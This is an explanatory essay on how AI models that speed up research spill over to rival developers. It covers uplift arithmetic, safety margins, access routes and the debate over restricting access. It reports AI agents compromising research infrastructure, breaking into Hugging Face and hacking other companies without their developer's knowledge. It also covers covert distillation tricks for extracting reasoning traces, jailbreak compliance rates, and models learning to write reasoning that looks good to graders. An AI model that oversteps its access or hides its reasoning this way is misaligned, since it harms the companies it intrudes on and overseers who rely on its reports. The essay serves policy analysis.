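# Spillover of AI research acceleration to competing and less cautious developers

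## How one developer's AI models speed up other developers' research

Companies that build large AI models now use those models to help build the next ones. Their staff hand over coding, debugging and much of the work of running experiments to the models, but still make most of the decisions about what to try. Many of these companies also sell their models to the public, and some developers publish theirs for anyone to download. As a result, the models also speed up research at other developers, including direct competitors. This effect is called *spillover*.

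Spillover matters to AI safety because it can reduce the benefit a cautious developer gets from using AI to speed up safety work. Such a developer may hope to finish the necessary work before anyone builds something dangerous, but the same AI help could let a less careful competitor build it sooner. How much of the benefit remains, if any, depends on what the competitor receives and by which route.

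### What AI research consists of

Suppose a researcher has the idea that a different ordering of the training data might make a model better at mathematics. The team then has to write the code that reorders the data, train a few small models with each ordering, find the bugs, read the results, and decide whether the change deserves a full-sized training run. This work also takes a great deal of computing power ("compute").

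Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which describes AI use inside the company, divides AI development into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting them, picking the next idea). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides it more finely, using six phases from the research institute Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

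Models have gone furthest in building and running. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025; the figure is self-reported. OpenAI, also by its own count, was getting 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of human labour in its research organisation by mid-August 2026. On one narrow test, making the code that trains a small model run faster, Anthropic reports a roughly 52-fold speed-up from its Claude Mythos Preview, where a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. (The company warns that the multiple depends on how much slack the starting code had, so the comparison with the human is the informative part.)

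AI has taken over much less of the work of deciding what to do. High-level planning is still a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents produce, and more than half of their successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Anthropic has tried to measure AI's overall contribution with a single index. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February 2026. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. However, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic concedes that the field has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to rate AI work carries risks.

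Subscribing to a competitor's model does not give a developer more computing power, and help with code is worth less to a developer that cannot run the experiments. Within a company, by contrast, computing power is easy to reassign. When OpenAI put its Astra model under tighter security in August 2026, the computing power for Astra-class experiments fell by 59 per cent in the following week, and work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity.

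### Uplift, marginal uplift and the safety margin

An AI developer whose models speed up other developers' research is like a bakery that designs a faster oven for itself and then sells it to other bakeries. The spillover is the other bakeries' faster baking. *Uplift* is the factor by which the oven multiplies a baker's speed, so if a batch that took four hours now takes two, the uplift is 2. *Marginal uplift* is the extra speed a bakery gets from this oven compared with the best other oven on the market. If the best other oven takes two hours and ten minutes, refusing to sell adds ten minutes to each batch at the other bakeries, which still save an hour and fifty minutes by using that oven.

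The same goes for a *research-accelerating model*, meaning one that does enough AI research work to make its users noticeably faster. A rival that loses access falls back on the next best model, so its loss depends on how good that model is. Stanford HAI (2026) found Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 25 points of one another in March 2026 on a leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers. On the leaderboard's chess-style rating scale, a 25-point lead means winning only about 54 per cent of comparisons. However, votes on chat answers are a weak guide to which model is best at a three-day research task, and a public ranking leaves out models that companies keep for their own staff. Marginal uplift could therefore be small on average but large for a particular model.

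Uplift also comes in several sizes, depending on whose speed someone measures. Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, gives a worked example. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Coding is only part of the job, though. If it took up a share β of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives

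researcher uplift = (growth in code output)^β.

With β at one half, researcher uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The laboratory as a whole speeds up by less, because its progress also depends on compute. Kwa uses an estimate that research speed grows with researcher uplift to the power 0.55, which turns 2.8 into about 1.8. Any of these three figures for the same company (8, 2.8 or 1.8) could be mistaken for "the speed-up from AI". Kwa presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. He also notes that the 8 is too high if AI-written code is wordier than human code. METR later estimated that Anthropic as a whole had sped up by a factor of about 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

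Here, a *rival* is any other developer working on comparable models, including open-source projects, whether or not it is hostile or careless. A *cautious developer* gives up some speed for safety, and whether a given company does so is a question of evidence. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Anthropic put about 6 per cent of its research compute into safety work in a sample week that July, according to a count cited by Raj, who also relays the company's warning that compute is an imperfect measure. Either fact can be read as evidence for or against the company's caution.

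The *safety margin* is the number of months between when the needed safety work is finished and when a rival reaches a dangerous capability. If the safety work will be finished in June and the rival will reach the capability in December, the margin is six months. If the safety researchers and the rival both get a model that speeds up research, the safety work might be finished in April and the rival might reach the capability in July. The margin would then fall to three months, even though the safety researchers got faster. If the rival reached the capability in March instead, the margin would be negative.

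### Four routes from one developer to another

The most direct route is an *API*, an interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. A rival's engineer might send a training script that keeps crashing and get back a corrected one, or send the logs of two hundred experiments and get back a list of those that went wrong. The rival pays by the amount of text processed. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's own median researcher, ranked by agent use, consumed more than $600 a day at API prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. A rival whose researchers matched that median would pay more than $150,000 per person over a year of 250 working days. A well-funded company can pay that for its whole staff, but most university groups cannot.

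The developer can withdraw API access at any time. It can close an account, or keep the account open and withhold one kind of help, as Anthropic did for AI research with its Claude Fable 5 model in 2026. One way to do the latter is with a *classifier*, a separate model that flags requests of a given kind. The system can then refuse a flagged request or use a *fallback*, which sends it to a weaker model. These measures don't undo help already given, so a rival that has used the developer's model to repair its training software keeps the repaired software.

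Coding products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex give customers a *coding agent*, a model that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little supervision. The model may be the same one the API offers, but the product adds software that lets the agent read a company's files, run its tests and try again after a failure. For a subscription or usage fee, a rival developer gets finished changes to its own code without having to build that software first. Anthropic reports that the average Claude Code user spends 20 hours a week using it, and that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software, has more than doubled since late 2025.

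That second figure points to an easily overlooked spillover. When a volunteer uses a subscription to improve a free library for training models, every developer who uses the library gains, including any whom the seller has cut off. As with the API, the seller withdraws access by closing individual accounts, which doesn't stop anyone from downloading the improved library.

When a developer releases a model with *open weights*, it publishes the numbers that training produced, so anyone, including a rival, can download, run and modify the model. The rival can use it in any volume without being monitored, and can retrain it for AI research. The files are usually free, but running a large model takes expensive chips. Licence terms vary. Epoch AI's table of models lists Alibaba's Qwen3-235B as unrestricted, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as restricted in use and Mistral Large 2 as non-commercial.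 A developer can sue over a broken licence but cannot recall the files.

The important decision is whether to publish a model's weights in the first place, and a company can decide differently for different models. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, and two days later it released GPT-5 without publishing its weights. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the open model scored 139.6 and the closed one 150.0. The open model also scored below o1, a closed model that OpenAI had released in December 2024.

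The fourth route is *distillation*, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, and some open-weight models have permissive licences that allow outsiders to do the same. *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body of large AI developers), uses "adversarial" only for covert distillation, which often breaks the teacher's terms of use. The copier sends the teacher a large set of problems, stores the answers and trains the student to reproduce them.

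Copiers especially want the *reasoning trace*, the intermediate text that a model produces before its final answer, because the student can learn from it how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. Most developers hide or summarise these traces. The Frontier Model Forum describes ways around this. A copier can ask the model to write out its steps, to criticise and improve somebody else's reasoning, or to grade answers and explain the grades in full. These requests are hard to police because honest users make them too.

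A copier must pay for the teacher's outputs and for the computing power to train the student, and the student's quality depends on the amount of both. The teacher's developer can cut off further collection once it notices, but the copier keeps the student and can use it for research indefinitely. The student may also lack its teacher's safeguards. The Forum warns that distilled coding models keep strong skills but learn little or none of the safety training. This is plausible, since the copier chooses which answers to collect, but the Forum's brief cites no experiment to support it, and the Forum's members are the firms that lose business to copies.

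Developers were speeding up one another's research through published ideas and staff who changed jobs long before their AI models did. In 2017, Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Rivals can get ideas almost for free, and nobody can withdraw those ideas afterward. A laboratory that does research faster has more ideas that rivals could get this way.

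Anthropic now treats this older route as a safety matter. It used its right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that disclosure risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He also called the material commercially sensitive, so it is unclear how much the safety concern alone influenced the redactions.

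### Where the worry comes from

The underlying idea dates to a 2002 paper on existential risks, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*. He doubted that anyone could halt technology as a whole, and instead suggested changing the order in which technologies arrive, by slowing down the dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. With nanotechnology, for example, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers acquired the means of attack, because a technology's further spread becomes very hard to stop once many hold it. He applied the principle to advanced AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

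A model that speeds up research is hard to classify under Bostrom's principle, because it is both protective and dangerous. In April 2026 Anthropic set Claude agents an open safety problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent, for about $18,000 of compute, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Bostrom would want to speed up this sort of work. But an agent that can design and run these experiments can also do so for experiments that make models more powerful, and its developer does not decide which kind an outside customer will pay for.

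By 2026, AI developers were making versions of this argument themselves. OpenAI wrote that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher, but that it could not assume safety would keep pace. Anthropic said that more time would probably be good, but that letting "the least cautious actors" catch up during a slowdown could leave everyone less safe. Anthropic was writing about slowing down, and the spillover argument applies the same reasoning to selling models. If it is dangerous to slow down and let careless rivals catch up, it should also be dangerous to sell them models that help them do so.

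In the autumn, some AI company leaders called for limits that would apply to all developers. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to make safety rules mandatory. Within a week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for regulation and a broader slowdown. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Sam Altman of OpenAI also urged a slower pace but argued, like Jensen Huang of Nvidia, that companies would manage it by themselves, while President Trump rejected any new rules. Amodei and Altman both run companies that would profit if their rivals slowed down, which is a reason to look for evidence from other sources, though it does not make them wrong.

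Some people argue that developers should restrict access to their research-accelerating models, or at least to the models' help with AI research, so that rivals do not share the speed-up. Others would keep access wide, arguing that rivals have nearly equal substitutes and that a restriction mostly hurts outside safety researchers and ordinary users. A third group thinks that no single company's choice about access changes much if the others continue as before, and wants limits that bind every developer at once.

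## The case that spillover cancels a cautious developer's safety gains

People who want developers to restrict their research-accelerating models usually rest their case on four premises:

1. The model speeds up capabilities research (work on making AI more powerful) at least as much as it speeds up safety research.
2. Rivals get the model's help too, whether they buy it, copy it or learn from it.
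3. Some of these rivals are less cautious than the developer that built the model.
4. The danger depends on whoever reaches a dangerous capability first, so a single careless developer is enough to cause it.

### Anthropic's account of speeding up its rivals

Anthropic makes a large part of this case against itself. Most of its *Risk Report* (February 2026) rates the harm that the company's own models might do directly, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and judges those risks low. Section 6.1 adds that even if Anthropic's models do no harm themselves, the company may be helping other developers to build equally dangerous ones sooner, "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards".

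Anthropic lists three ways its research acceleration could spill over to other developers. They might distil its models, which its terms of service forbid. They might obtain its trade secrets through leaks, or work out how it made an improvement by studying the finished model. And its commercial success might draw more investment into the industry, and its orders for computing power might encourage suppliers to build more.

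Anthropic's list of ways it speeds up rivals leaves out the simplest one, in which a rival's engineer pays for Claude and uses it to do research. Yet elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic expects major technology companies, "including, in some cases, other frontier AI developers", to make substantial use of Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. It also analyses whether a Claude model with bad goals could sabotage research at other large AI developers, a worry that makes little sense unless those developers use Claude.

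Anthropic also does not conclude that it should stop selling. It says it is unclear whether faster AI development makes the world more or less safe, and gives reasons on both sides. Faster development leaves less time to study systems that are advanced enough to be informative but too weak to be dangerous, less time to improve safety practices by trial and error, and less time for lawmakers and everyone else to adapt. But it may preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian governments. It may also mean that advanced AI comes from something like today's training methods, which Anthropic thinks are less likely than some alternatives to produce dangerous goals. Finally, advanced AI may arrive before computer hardware becomes so plentiful that progress is even more abrupt.

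Spillover undermines the hope of preserving a democratic lead, because a speed-up that also reaches developers in authoritarian countries doesn't help democracies stay ahead. It doesn't weaken the points about training methods and hardware, because they don't depend on who gets the help.

Anthropic calls these effects a caveat to its finding that the risk from models automating research was "very low". According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic did not adequately support that finding.

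### Does capabilities research gain as much as safety research?

An agent that can run a safety researcher's experiments can also run those of an engineer at a rival company who is trying to improve a model's mathematics. The engineer may benefit more, because a score on a mathematics test shows at once whether the agent's change worked. Many safety problems have no such score. For example, nobody can mark the answer to "would this model behave differently if it were sure that nobody was watching?", and models are less reliable where nobody can check their answers. The safety researcher also needs to trust the agent, since a model that learned flawed behavior in training might do the safety work badly in ways that are hard to notice.

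A developer could try to build models that are especially good at the conceptual reasoning that safety research needs. But better conceptual reasoning would probably also help capabilities research, because deciding what to try next is the part of that work that AI has taken over least.

Limited compute tends to favor safety research, because a rival with faster engineers may still have to wait for chips, whereas much safety research uses small or already trained models. The headline figures from Anthropic and OpenAI cover their research as a whole, so they don't show whether safety or capabilities research gains more. The premise that capabilities research gains more is therefore plausible but unproven, though a rival can still win the race even if it is false.

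### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the necessary safety work takes 48 months at today's speed and the fastest careless rival is 30 months away from a dangerous capability. The rival arrives 18 months before the safety work ends, so the safety margin is −18 months.

Now suppose the cautious developer builds a model that doubles the speed of safety work and keeps it private. The safety work takes 24 months and the rival still needs 30, so the margin is +6 months. If the rival also gets the model and becomes 1.5 times as fast, it arrives after 20 months, and the margin is 20 − 24 = −4 months.

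In general,

safety margin = R/r − S/s,

where R is the number of months the rival would need without AI help, S is the number of months the safety work would need without it, and r and s are the two speed-ups. With R at 30, S at 48 and s at 2, the margin is zero when r is 1.25. So the rival only has to get a quarter faster to use up the whole six months. And in the shared case the model helped safety research more (2 times) than it helped the rival (1.5 times), yet the rival still got there first.

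In this example, then, spillover makes the safety work late again, but by 4 months instead of the 18 it would have been without AI help. Keeping the model private improved the margin by 24 months, and sharing it removed 10 of those. Sharing would leave the margin worse than no AI help only if the model made the rival more than five times as fast.

The value of the remaining gain depends on what happens after the rival arrives. If the rival's system does irreversible damage within days, it makes no difference whether the safety work is four months late or eighteen. But if the rival is slow to use the system, or the damage builds up gradually, four months of exposure is much less bad than eighteen.

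The effect of a shared model also depends on the starting margin. If the model doubles everyone's speed, it halves the gap between the two dates, whichever comes first. A margin of −18 improves to −9, but a margin of +6 shrinks to +3. Equal help therefore hurts a developer that would have finished in time anyway and helps one that would have been late.

Anthropic does not plan to release an internal model that it calls "Model 2", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The model scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3 per cent for Claude Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026). Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may be holding the model back because it is specialised for internal work, because it is too dangerous to release,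 or because Anthropic worries that it would accelerate others.

The +6 rests on a further assumption, because finishing the safety work before the rival arrives only helps if the rival uses the results or somebody can use them to protect everyone else. Anthropic says it wants to make safety practices easy enough for other developers to copy, and that only a company that builds leading models can do this well. But a careless rival is, almost by definition, the developer least likely to adopt a practice that requires any sacrifice. So if rivals are careless, private use is also worth less than the calculation suggests.

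### Safety work that AI help cannot shorten

The calculation so far assumes that safety work doubles in speed when researchers get enough help, but some of it may not. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, made this point in 2022 in *A note about differential technological development*. He was answering researchers who defended their work by saying that it advanced capabilities but advanced safety even more.

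Soares imagines that 1,000 person-years of research would be enough to align an artificial general intelligence (AGI), that is, to make an AI with broadly human-level abilities reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Researchers can do 900 of those years in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 come in four 25-year pieces, which adding more people cannot shorten.

If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish the long pieces of research. If it comes two years sooner, they won't get finished, even if the work that brought it forward also completed all 900 person-years of the rest. A researcher who counted only person-years would see that work as a large net gain.

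Soares classes observing how current models behave as parallel work, because thousands of people can do it at once. He classes theoretical work as serial, because it may need somebody to spend years rebuilding the basic concepts and then a new generation of researchers who grew up with them. He admits that the division isn't clean. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* suggested that parts of interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) may also have to happen in sequence, such as finding out how best to interpret the current type of model.

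He also considers the reply that alignment will get easier near the end, because there will be an advanced system to study and many more talented people will want to study it. He answers that extra people only help with work that can be done in parallel.

Suppose that 12 of the 48 months in the earlier example are of this kind. AI help halves the other 36 to 18, so the safety work takes 30 months. Even if the developer keeps the model private, it finishes just as the rival arrives. If the rival gets the model too, the margin is −10 months.

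| Illustrative case | Safety work ends | Rival arrives | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | month 48 | month 30 | −18 |
| Private model | month 24 | month 30 | +6 |
| Shared model | month 24 | month 20 | −4 |
| Private model, 12 months fixed | month 30 | month 30 | 0 |
| Shared model, 12 months fixed | month 30 | month 20 | −10 |

The fixed months also lower the rival speedup at which sharing does more harm than good. With 12 fixed months, the margin becomes worse than with no AI help once the rival works more than 2.5 times as fast as before, rather than five times. If more than 18 months were fixed, even a model that helped both sides equally would make the margin worse. With 24 fixed months, for example, doubling both sides' speed changes the margin from −18 months to −21.

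It is hard to say how much safety work really takes a fixed amount of time. Soares offered his numbers as a toy model, and he had human researchers in mind. An AI agent might get through a long chain of reasoning faster than a person, because it reads faster and doesn't sleep. But no agent can shorten a study that follows a model's behaviour in ordinary use for a year, and it probably can't do much to help a legislature pass a law faster. People may also need time to understand the agents' findings before they can responsibly rely on them.

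### When an early speed-up matters more than a late one

In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), Conjecture, a London AI company founded to work on safety, argued against the common defence that capabilities work does little harm if others would soon have done it anyway.

Conjecture was responding to the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. Christiano argued that the method had mattered little so far and that, as it came to matter more, others would increasingly have developed it anyway. A developer that sells a research-accelerating model can similarly defend itself by arguing that its rivals would otherwise buy one from someone else.

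One of Conjecture's answers is that "soon" can mean years. A small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text-based game, knew that models do better when they write out their reasoning step by step. According to *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the technique took a few years to become more widely known, and developers then began training models to use it.

This was a fair point about the early 2020s, but Conjecture attributed the delay to the small number of researchers at the cutting edge and the lack of commercial pressure before ChatGPT. Competition is far greater in 2026, so by Conjecture's own reasoning somebody else is now more likely to get there soon. How much a rival would lose by switching to its next best option is an empirical question about marginal uplift.

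Conjecture also warned that if every safety researcher used this excuse, their small accelerations would add up. Likewise, if three companies sell almost equally good models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change very little, even though the three models together speed up the whole field.

Its most disputed claim is about compounding. Conjecture argued that progress in AI is roughly exponential until a research direction runs out, so a small push early on can bring the dangerous moment much closer. Critics in the comments under *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* replied that this doesn't follow from the exponential model. If capability C grows in proportion to its current level,

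dC/dt = kC,

then a discovery that doubles C overnight brings every later milestone forward by one doubling time. If capability doubles every year, that is one year, whether the discovery comes now or five years from now. Conjecture answered that it had drawn its graph only to illustrate that compounding exists, and hadn't meant it as a precise model.

The critics are right about a one-off discovery, but a research-accelerating model raises k, the rate of progress, for as long as the rival keeps using it. If a rival is 30 months from a dangerous capability when it gets the model, and becomes 1.5 times as fast, it will reach that capability 10 months sooner. If it gets the model with 12 months to go, it will get there four months sooner. So early access does bring the capability forward by more than late access, though for a different reason from the one Conjecture gave.

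This somewhat supports delaying a release even if the developer can't prevent rivals from getting the model eventually. In the example without fixed months, suppose the cautious developer keeps the model private for a year and then sells it. The rival has 18 months of work left at that point, does it in 12, and arrives at month 24. The margin goes from −4 to 0.

Conjecture also argues that people should be especially suspicious of reasons for accelerating AI, because finding them brings so much money and prestige. One commenter, who had worked on safety at Google DeepMind and at a university centre, said this didn't match the incentives there. The argument seems stronger for a company that earns money from every rival it supplies, although withholding a model from competitors can also be profitable.

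A direct reply from April 2023, *In favor of accelerating problems you're trying to solve*, uses the example of John von Neumann, who helped develop the first nuclear weapons and later advocated mutually assured destruction, the policy of deterring nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate in kind. The author credits that policy with helping to prevent nuclear war and concludes that von Neumann's early weapons work contributed to stability.

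The analogy fits spillover poorly. If deterrence works, it works on a government that understands the threat and wants to survive. It wouldn't stop a careless developer from causing a disaster by accident. Also, on this account, von Neumann didn't contribute to stability by giving the other side better tools for building bombs.

### Are the rivals less cautious?

The premise that some rivals are less cautious is easy for a leading company to assert, and flattering to it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is a recent attempt by outsiders to compare developers. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its panel of seven AI researchers and governance experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. These are some of the grades:

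| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | F | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

A safety framework is a company's published plan for what it will do as its models become more dangerous. "Existential safety" refers to whether the company has a credible strategy for preventing an AI catastrophe affecting all of humanity.

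Part of the wide gap between the top three and the bottom three reflects how much each company discloses. Ten of the 37 indicators are about sharing information, and a developer that keeps its safety tests secret gets little credit for them. One indicator is whether the company answered the institute's survey, which Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A careful company could still lose marks on either.

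Some of the criticisms are harder to explain away. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, no results from tests of whether xAI's models could do AI research, and no procedure connecting xAI's danger thresholds to its release decisions. According to Mowshowitz, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has said that it has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had not published a full safety framework.

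Government testing supports the same conclusion about DeepSeek, at least for an older model. In the autumn of 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. The centre belongs to a government that is competing with China over AI. The test also measured how well a finished model refuses bad requests, which is only a rough guide to how its developer would handle something more dangerous.

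It's reasonable to believe that some rivals are less cautious than Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. But the argument works only if a rival is both careless and fast enough to win the race. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are close to Anthropic in both capability and their grades in the safety index, and the difference between a C+ and a C is too small to be strong evidence that one developer is less cautious than another. Mistral came last for safety, but if it is years behind, its carelessness matters less.

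xAI fits the description best. It has a failing grade, and in March 2026 it was within 25 points of the other leaders on the chat leaderboard that Stanford HAI reported. For the others, much depends on whether spillover itself can bring a slow, careless developer up to the front.

The index also favors the leaders in one respect, because its evidence stops on 3 June 2026. That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, members of the US Congress wrote to Anthropic about three incidents in which its models had hacked other companies without Anthropic's knowledge (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs of its models, but in a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, the lawmakers complained that the company still hadn't fully answered whether those three incidents were the only ones.

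Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's August risk report also disclosed that these classifiers did not run on conversations with its contractors for eleven months, until April 2026.

Mowshowitz lists other failures that Anthropic disclosed. In one case, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without restrictions or monitoring. In another, Anthropic directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production training run. The company also exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training, which is risky because a model may learn to write reasoning that looks good instead of revealing what it is doing.

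Axios reported that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the cybersecurity incidents, but was not slowing development broadly.

These failures show that a company with the best safety grade can still be careless in important ways. They don't show that its rivals are any better, because most of the details come from Anthropic's own disclosures, and a developer that publishes little could have made similar mistakes without outsiders knowing. Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least as bad and was surprised that Anthropic disclosed them. Its willingness to do so is some evidence of caution, although the mistakes themselves count against it.

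The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Anthropic changed its pledge in February 2026. It would no longer commit to delaying potentially dangerous research on its own if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to a newsletter by the law firm Cravath (2026).

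Anthropic's commitment to wait depends on its lead, and spillover can shrink that lead. If a rival uses Claude to catch up, Anthropic's own policy no longer requires it to hold back. In the worked example, the cautious developer finishes its safety work before building anything dangerous, no matter how close the rival gets. A developer that instead stopped waiting once the rival caught up could be the first to reach the dangerous capability.

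## The case for wide access

A developer that withholds research help from everyone else still uses its best model itself, so outsiders have to trust its caution, and many don't. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to weaken the model's help with building large language models without telling the user. Protests led it to make the restriction visible within two days. Some critics had objected only to the secrecy, but others objected to the restriction itself. One of these, the open-source developer Simon Willison (2026), welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop "this category of refusals entirely".

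People who favour wide access argue that refusing access does little harm to a leading rival, which has good models of its own, but a lot of harm to outside researchers. They also object that it leaves power with a few companies. Some add that sales fund safety work, and that safety methods spread between developers just as capabilities do.

The best-known critics have interests of their own. Nathan Lambert builds open models, most recently at the research institute AI2, and needs the help that Anthropic wanted to withhold. Dean Ball, who drafted much of the US government's AI Action Plan, attacked the policy while working at a think tank. The following week he took a job at OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor (Page, 2026, *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*).

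### Safety researchers outside the large companies

Anthropic estimated that its restriction would affect about 0.03 per cent of Fable's traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepts that few people would notice, but objects that those few include the people who study and explain AI outside the leading companies, whose work he considers crucial to keeping the technology safe. Safety researchers are a tiny share of Claude's users, so a restriction could affect many of them and still affect only 0.03 per cent of traffic.

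It is also hard to exempt safety researchers from the restrictions. Training code for making a model less deceptive looks much like training code for making it better at mathematics, so a classifier working only from the code will have trouble telling them apart. Fable's filters also flagged harmless requests in other fields at first. In launch week, asking "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

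*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), an Anthropic study, gives an idea of what outsiders could do with a good model. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known faults of language models, such as deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to bypass safeguards. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip, looked at the score and tried again. The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

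Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers, with up to eight hours each, did worse than the agents. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could revise their ideas after seeing a score and the researchers couldn't. The researchers cost $150 an hour and each agent about $4 an hour. Five agents worked in parallel for at most 48 hours, so a full run cost less than $1,000 in model fees, plus the cost of the chips. Many university groups could afford that.

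But the study used Opus 4.8, the model that now answers when Fable's classifier flags a request about building language models, so Anthropic's restriction wouldn't stop an outside group from repeating the work. Opus 4.8 is also not far behind Fable on at least one measure. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that Fable scored 53.3 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and Opus 4.8 scored 45.7. This is a good reply to Lambert, but if outside safety researchers lose little by falling back on Opus 4.8, a rival's engineers may lose little too, and then the restriction achieves little.

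Supporters of restriction could instead propose exempting named safety researchers. Anthropic already gives a few trusted organisations Mythos 5, a version of Fable without its strict biology and cybersecurity safeguards. A similar list for AI research would serve well-known institutes better than a doctoral student with an unconventional idea, and Anthropic would decide whose work counts as safety research.

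### How much outside help would be enough

In the worked example, sharing the model left the safety work four months late, because the work took 24 months and the careless rival arrived after 20. That calculation left out the contribution of outside researchers. If they also use the model, and their work raises the speed-up of safety work from 2 to 2.5, the safety work takes 48/2.5 = 19.2 months. The safety margin is then 20 − 19.2 = 0.8 months, or about three and a half weeks.

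One way to get from 2 to 2.5 is for the model to make every safety researcher 2.5 times as productive, with outsiders doing a third of the work. If the outsiders had no AI help at all, the overall speed-up would be

(2/3 × 2.5) + (1/3 × 1) = 2.

A survey by METR (2026) helps judge whether 2.5 is realistic. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students, how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question, and respondents expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of its early-2025 experiment, in which people overestimated the effect of AI on their speed by 40 percentage points on average.

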